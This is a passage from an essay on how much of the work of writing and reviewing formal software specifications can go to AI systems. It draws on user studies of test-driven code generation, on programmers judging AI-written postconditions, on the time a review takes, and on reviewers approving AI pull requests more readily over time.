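AI can't determine which properties are worth the effort, or what the owner should give up for them. MongoDB's developers accepted a weaker guarantee to reduce delays, and they could not have learned from studying the Raft protocol whether their customers would mind. Ranking specifications by the bugs they prevent is an open problem, according to Lahiri, and even a perfect ranking wouldn't show how much each bug would hurt the courier company.

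The main danger is that a specification will leave something out. When Claude Opus 4.8 wrote its own specifications for SWE-Proof, only 56% passed an audit by Ma and colleagues. The rest failed mostly because they left some required behaviour unspecified. People omit things too. In a New York Times report on start-ups that want AI to verify ordinary software, Metz points out that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application.

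### Settling ambiguity

Lahiri gives "remove duplicates" as an example of an ambiguous request. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the user may want 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number, or 1, 3, 4, which drops every repeated number. AI can find an input like this one, where the two readings give different results. It can sometimes tell from old documents which one the user meant, but otherwise it has to ask the user.

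TiCoder, the system behind Lahiri's main evidence, starts with the test that splits the AI-written programs most evenly. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, tried it on 15 people. Each participant did three short Python tasks, using a different assistant for each. Each task gave them four faulty AI-written programs and one correct program from an existing set of exercises, and they had to find the correct one. One assistant just showed all five programs. Another first asked whether two tests should pass and removed the programs that conflicted with the answers. The third asked participants to supply the tests' outputs themselves.

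| Help before choosing | Tasks correct | Reported mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 45 |
| Accept or reject two tests | 84% | 28 |
| Supply two outputs | 64% | 30 |

The improvement in correctness was statistically significant only for accepting or rejecting tests. Part of that improvement may come from having fewer programs to read, since correct answers left three or four instead of five. Lahiri describes the participants as professional developers, but the study's table lists nine of the 15 as academics.

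One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer agreed with it, but half of those who had to supply their own answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it. In another task, though, participants rejected the wrong outputs they saw.

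A wrong answer makes TiCoder remove every correct program. In a larger test by the same team, with four models and two sets of problems, the share of correct programs rose by an average of 46 percentage points within five questions. But the answers came from a reference solution, so they were never wrong. A person who answers each question correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets all five right only 59% of the time. The owner therefore needs a way to skip a question they aren't sure about.

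### Judging whether the formal text is faithful

People often fail to spot a wrong postcondition by reading it. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-written postconditions for small functions. Each participant saw up to ten, along with the code and an English description. They recognised 74% of the correct postconditions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases.

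The gap was widest for a function that returns the elements two lists share, without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right result is [1]. The incorrect postcondition rejected that result because it counted the repeated 1 in the first list. Only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed the error, while 92% recognised the correct postcondition for the same function.

Suppose 20 of 100 specifications are wrong and a reviewer performs as these programmers did. The reviewer approves about 59 of the 80 good ones and 10 of the 20 bad ones. About 15% of the approved specifications are still wrong, compared with 20% before the review. The reviewer also sends back 21 good ones for unnecessary work.

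Adding an explanation in English didn't make people's judgements more accurate. Explanations that left out part of the postcondition led to worse judgements than exact ones did, and made people more confident than having no explanation did. More experienced programmers did no better.

The study used older models and short functions. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, though the remaining ones could be harder to see. The participants also judged code they had no stake in, and an owner who knows the business might notice more.

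AI can help by preparing examples for people to judge. In a follow-up with ten programmers, those who thought a postcondition was wrong often worked through an example that broke it, usually to confirm an existing suspicion. An AI system could supply such examples before anyone becomes suspicious.

Automated checks can also test a specification. If the owner provides an input with its correct output, the specification should accept that pair and reject the same input with an altered output. Lahiri reports that this test found a flaw in a Dafny specification that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". The specification, written for the same shared-elements task, required everything in the result to be in both lists but didn't require the result to contain everything the lists shared, so an empty result always passed. Across the evaluation, the automated checks found three mislabelled specifications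 and two inconsistent ones that the human labellers had missed.

The order in which an AI system reads the requirement and the code may also matter. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) proposes RULER, a method in which a model works out the expected preconditions and postconditions from the English requirement before it uses the code. This should make the model less likely to copy a bug from the code into the specification.

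None of these checks can establish that the specification is faithful, because someone who knows what the software is for has to supply the right outputs. But the checks let the owner judge outputs instead of formulas, and TiCoder's results suggest that people are better at judging outputs.

### Approving changes

When an implementer proposes a change to the specification, AI can show whether the change weakens or strengthens it, find a small case that the two versions treat differently, and list the proofs that would break.

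Suppose the courier company's AI system proposes a precondition that every parcel weighs more than zero. The comparison shows that the program could then do anything with a parcel recorded as 0 kg, the scale's reading when it fails. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often the scale fails and whether clerks can handle those parcels by hand. AI can look up the failure rate if the company records it, but a manager must decide whether to give the clerks the extra work and answer for the result.

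### How long the reading takes

Ma and colleagues, who trained models against a verifier, give the median length of a specification as 16 lines in DafnyBench and 117 in SWE-Proof. If an owner has 500 specifications of 117 lines and reads 100 lines an hour, the reading takes

500 × 117 / 100 = 585 hours

That is nearly 15 weeks of full-time work. At 16 lines each, it would take 80 hours.

The total depends heavily on the assumed reading speed. At 100 lines an hour, each specification takes 70 minutes. At 50 lines an hour, the total doubles to 1,170 hours. Kaufman and Murali's participants spent an average of 134 seconds on each postcondition. At that pace, a specification with SWE-Proof's median of four preconditions and eight postconditions would take about 27 minutes, and all 500 would take 223 hours. But those participants missed half of the errors, so planning on their speed would be unwise.

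The calculation also treats the median as an average, but a few very long specifications would raise the total without changing the median. And it assumes that one person reads everything once and that nothing is revised.

Reusing definitions would reduce how much the owner has to read. If a third of each specification came from a shared library of 2,000 lines, the owner could read the library once and then 78 new lines per specification. The library would deserve closer reading, because a mistake in a shared definition affects every specification that uses it. Lahiri suggests that class invariants, which are properties that a whole module must always preserve, could save more. He says one well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of specifications for individual functions.

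| What the owner reads | Lines | Hours at 100 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|
| All 500, at 117 lines each | 58,500 | 585 |
| All 500, with a shared library | 41,000 | 410 |
| The riskiest 100 and a random 40 of the rest | 16,380 | 164 |

Review by risk saves the most, but it leaves 360 specifications unread. If 5% of the 400 lower-risk specifications are faulty, a random sample of 40 will very probably include at least one faulty specification. A reviewer who notices only half of the faults would still have about a 64% chance of finding at least one. That would warn the owner that something is wrong, but the sample is too small to find all 20 faulty specifications. The method also relies on someone knowing which specifications are risky, and a billing rule that looks dull may matter a great deal.

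Ma and colleagues say that re-deriving everything in SWE-Proof, their 500-task benchmark, by hand isn't feasible, so they rely on automated checks and AI auditors. They also inspected some tasks themselves and found those correct.

### Whether approval becomes a formality

The best evidence that people pay less attention as they approve more work comes from ordinary code review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in their latest reviews than in their first. Over the same months, approval of pull requests written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient.

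The agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality and say they can't rule this out. They still think habit is more likely, because reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to be those whose comments fell most.

Studies of permission prompts, in which an agent asks before it acts, support the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Similarly, an owner who sees only a changed formula isn't shown what the change would do.

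*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so tools shouldn't treat it as a preference. Otherwise, a system that learns from a tired owner's approvals could infer that the owner prefers weaker specifications.

However, even in the second half of their reviews, Yu's reviewers approved well under half of the time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have been saving their attention for the moments that needed it.

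Specifications also have an advantage over ordinary code here because a solver can often prove that a reworded clause means the same as the old one. When it does, the owner has nothing to decide. The owner therefore gets fewer requests, each with a specific case attached.

Approval will probably become a formality wherever owners receive a steady stream of formulas to sign. Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers and rechecking long runs of approvals. A more direct test is to occasionally submit a change with a known fault and see whether the owner rejects it. If owners often approve these changes, their other approvals can't be relied on much either, and the team should reduce the number of requests before asking people to concentrate harder.

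### Whether people should hand over more

If programmers miss half of the wrong postconditions, there is reason to doubt that they should have the final say. AI systems may already formalise better than many of the people who would check them. An audit by AI agents exposed errors in about half of CLEVER's human-written references. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in ACSL, a specification language for C, rated AI-written specifications about as highly as the reference ones. Insisting on human judgement could make the software worse and take hundreds of hours.

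The ratings are weak support for this. They covered only 14 functions, and every tool in the comparison had produced a specification for each one. They also measured how good the specifications looked to readers, which Kaufman and Murali's results show can be very different from how correct they are.

A stronger objection is that writing accurate logic and knowing what somebody wants are different skills. An AI system could formalise both readings of "remove duplicates" correctly and still pick the wrong one.

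Letting an AI draft the specification may also make people worse at the deciding and reviewing they still have to do. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) found that developers understood AI-generated code less well than code they had written themselves. If the same is true of specifications, owners who never write one will find it harder to notice when a draft is wrong.

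A team can give AI some of the four tasks and keep the others. AI can write nearly all of the formal text, and it can do much of the checking for faithfulness where it checks better than people. To find out whether it does, a team could take 40 specifications whose meaning it has already settled, plant a fault in half of them, and give all 40 to an AI reviewer and to its own staff. If the AI catches more of the faults without rejecting more of the good specifications, the staff have little reason to read every formula. They would then have more time for choosing properties, answering questions about particular cases and deciding which guarantees to give up.
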